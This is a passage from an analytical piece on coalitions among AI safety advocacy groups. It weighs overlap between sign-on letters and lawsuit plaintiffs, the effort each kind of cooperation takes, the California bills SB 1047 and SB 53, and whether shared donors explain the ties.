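| June letter and Senate letter | About 130 and 20 | At least 6 | About 144 | At least 4% | At least 30% |

The overlap percentage is misleading when the lists differ greatly in size. Even if all four plaintiffs had signed the Senate letter, the overlap would have been only 4/20, or 20 percent. The last column is more informative then, but with three or four organizations, a single change alters it substantially.

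The results also depend on how one counts affiliates. Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and its national affiliate, Economic Security Project Action, signed the Senate letter. If the two count as one organization, all three sponsors of each bill signed the letter, and the overlap rises from 10 to 15 percent.

Some overlap would occur by chance, and the amount depends on how many organizations might have joined. If the four plaintiffs came at random from 200 groups that included all the letter's signers, the chance that two or more had signed would be about 5 percent. With 60 groups, it would be about 41 percent. Nobody has a list of the groups that considered joining, so the overlap alone can't show that earlier ties mattered.

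### How much a signature shows

Many of these lists come from sign-on letters, which take so little work to sign that they reveal little about cooperation. If each signature on the Senate letter took an hour of staff time, the 20 organizations spent 20 hours on it, apart from the drafting. Three sponsors that each assigned one employee half-time to a bill for a year would spend about 3,000 hours. Counting the letter and the bill as one coalition each would hide nearly all of this difference.

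The more demanding efforts, the California bills and the lawsuit, had only three or four members each. AI safety organizations do not seem to have a coordinating body like the steering groups of the landmine and nuclear campaigns. The letters with many signatories are therefore weak evidence that the conditions for a lasting coalition exist, though the letters may help groups find partners for one.

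The threat of preemption explains the largest letters well. It explains the California partnership less well, because that partnership began before Congress took up preemption and continued after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Earlier ties help explain why Encode and Economic Security California Action worked together again on SB 53, but not why they first did so in 2024. A more likely reason is their shared interest in SB 1047, which offered each sponsor something it wanted.

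Shared donors could also explain some of the cooperation among safety organizations. Two groups may meet often, hold similar views and sign the same letters because the same foundation funds both, even if neither has persuaded the other of anything. Shared donors hardly explain safety organizations' work with unions, churches and long-established consumer groups, which have other sources of money. To separate the influence of donors from that of earlier ties, a researcher would need each group's funding history, the dates when the groups first worked together and the names of those that declined to join.
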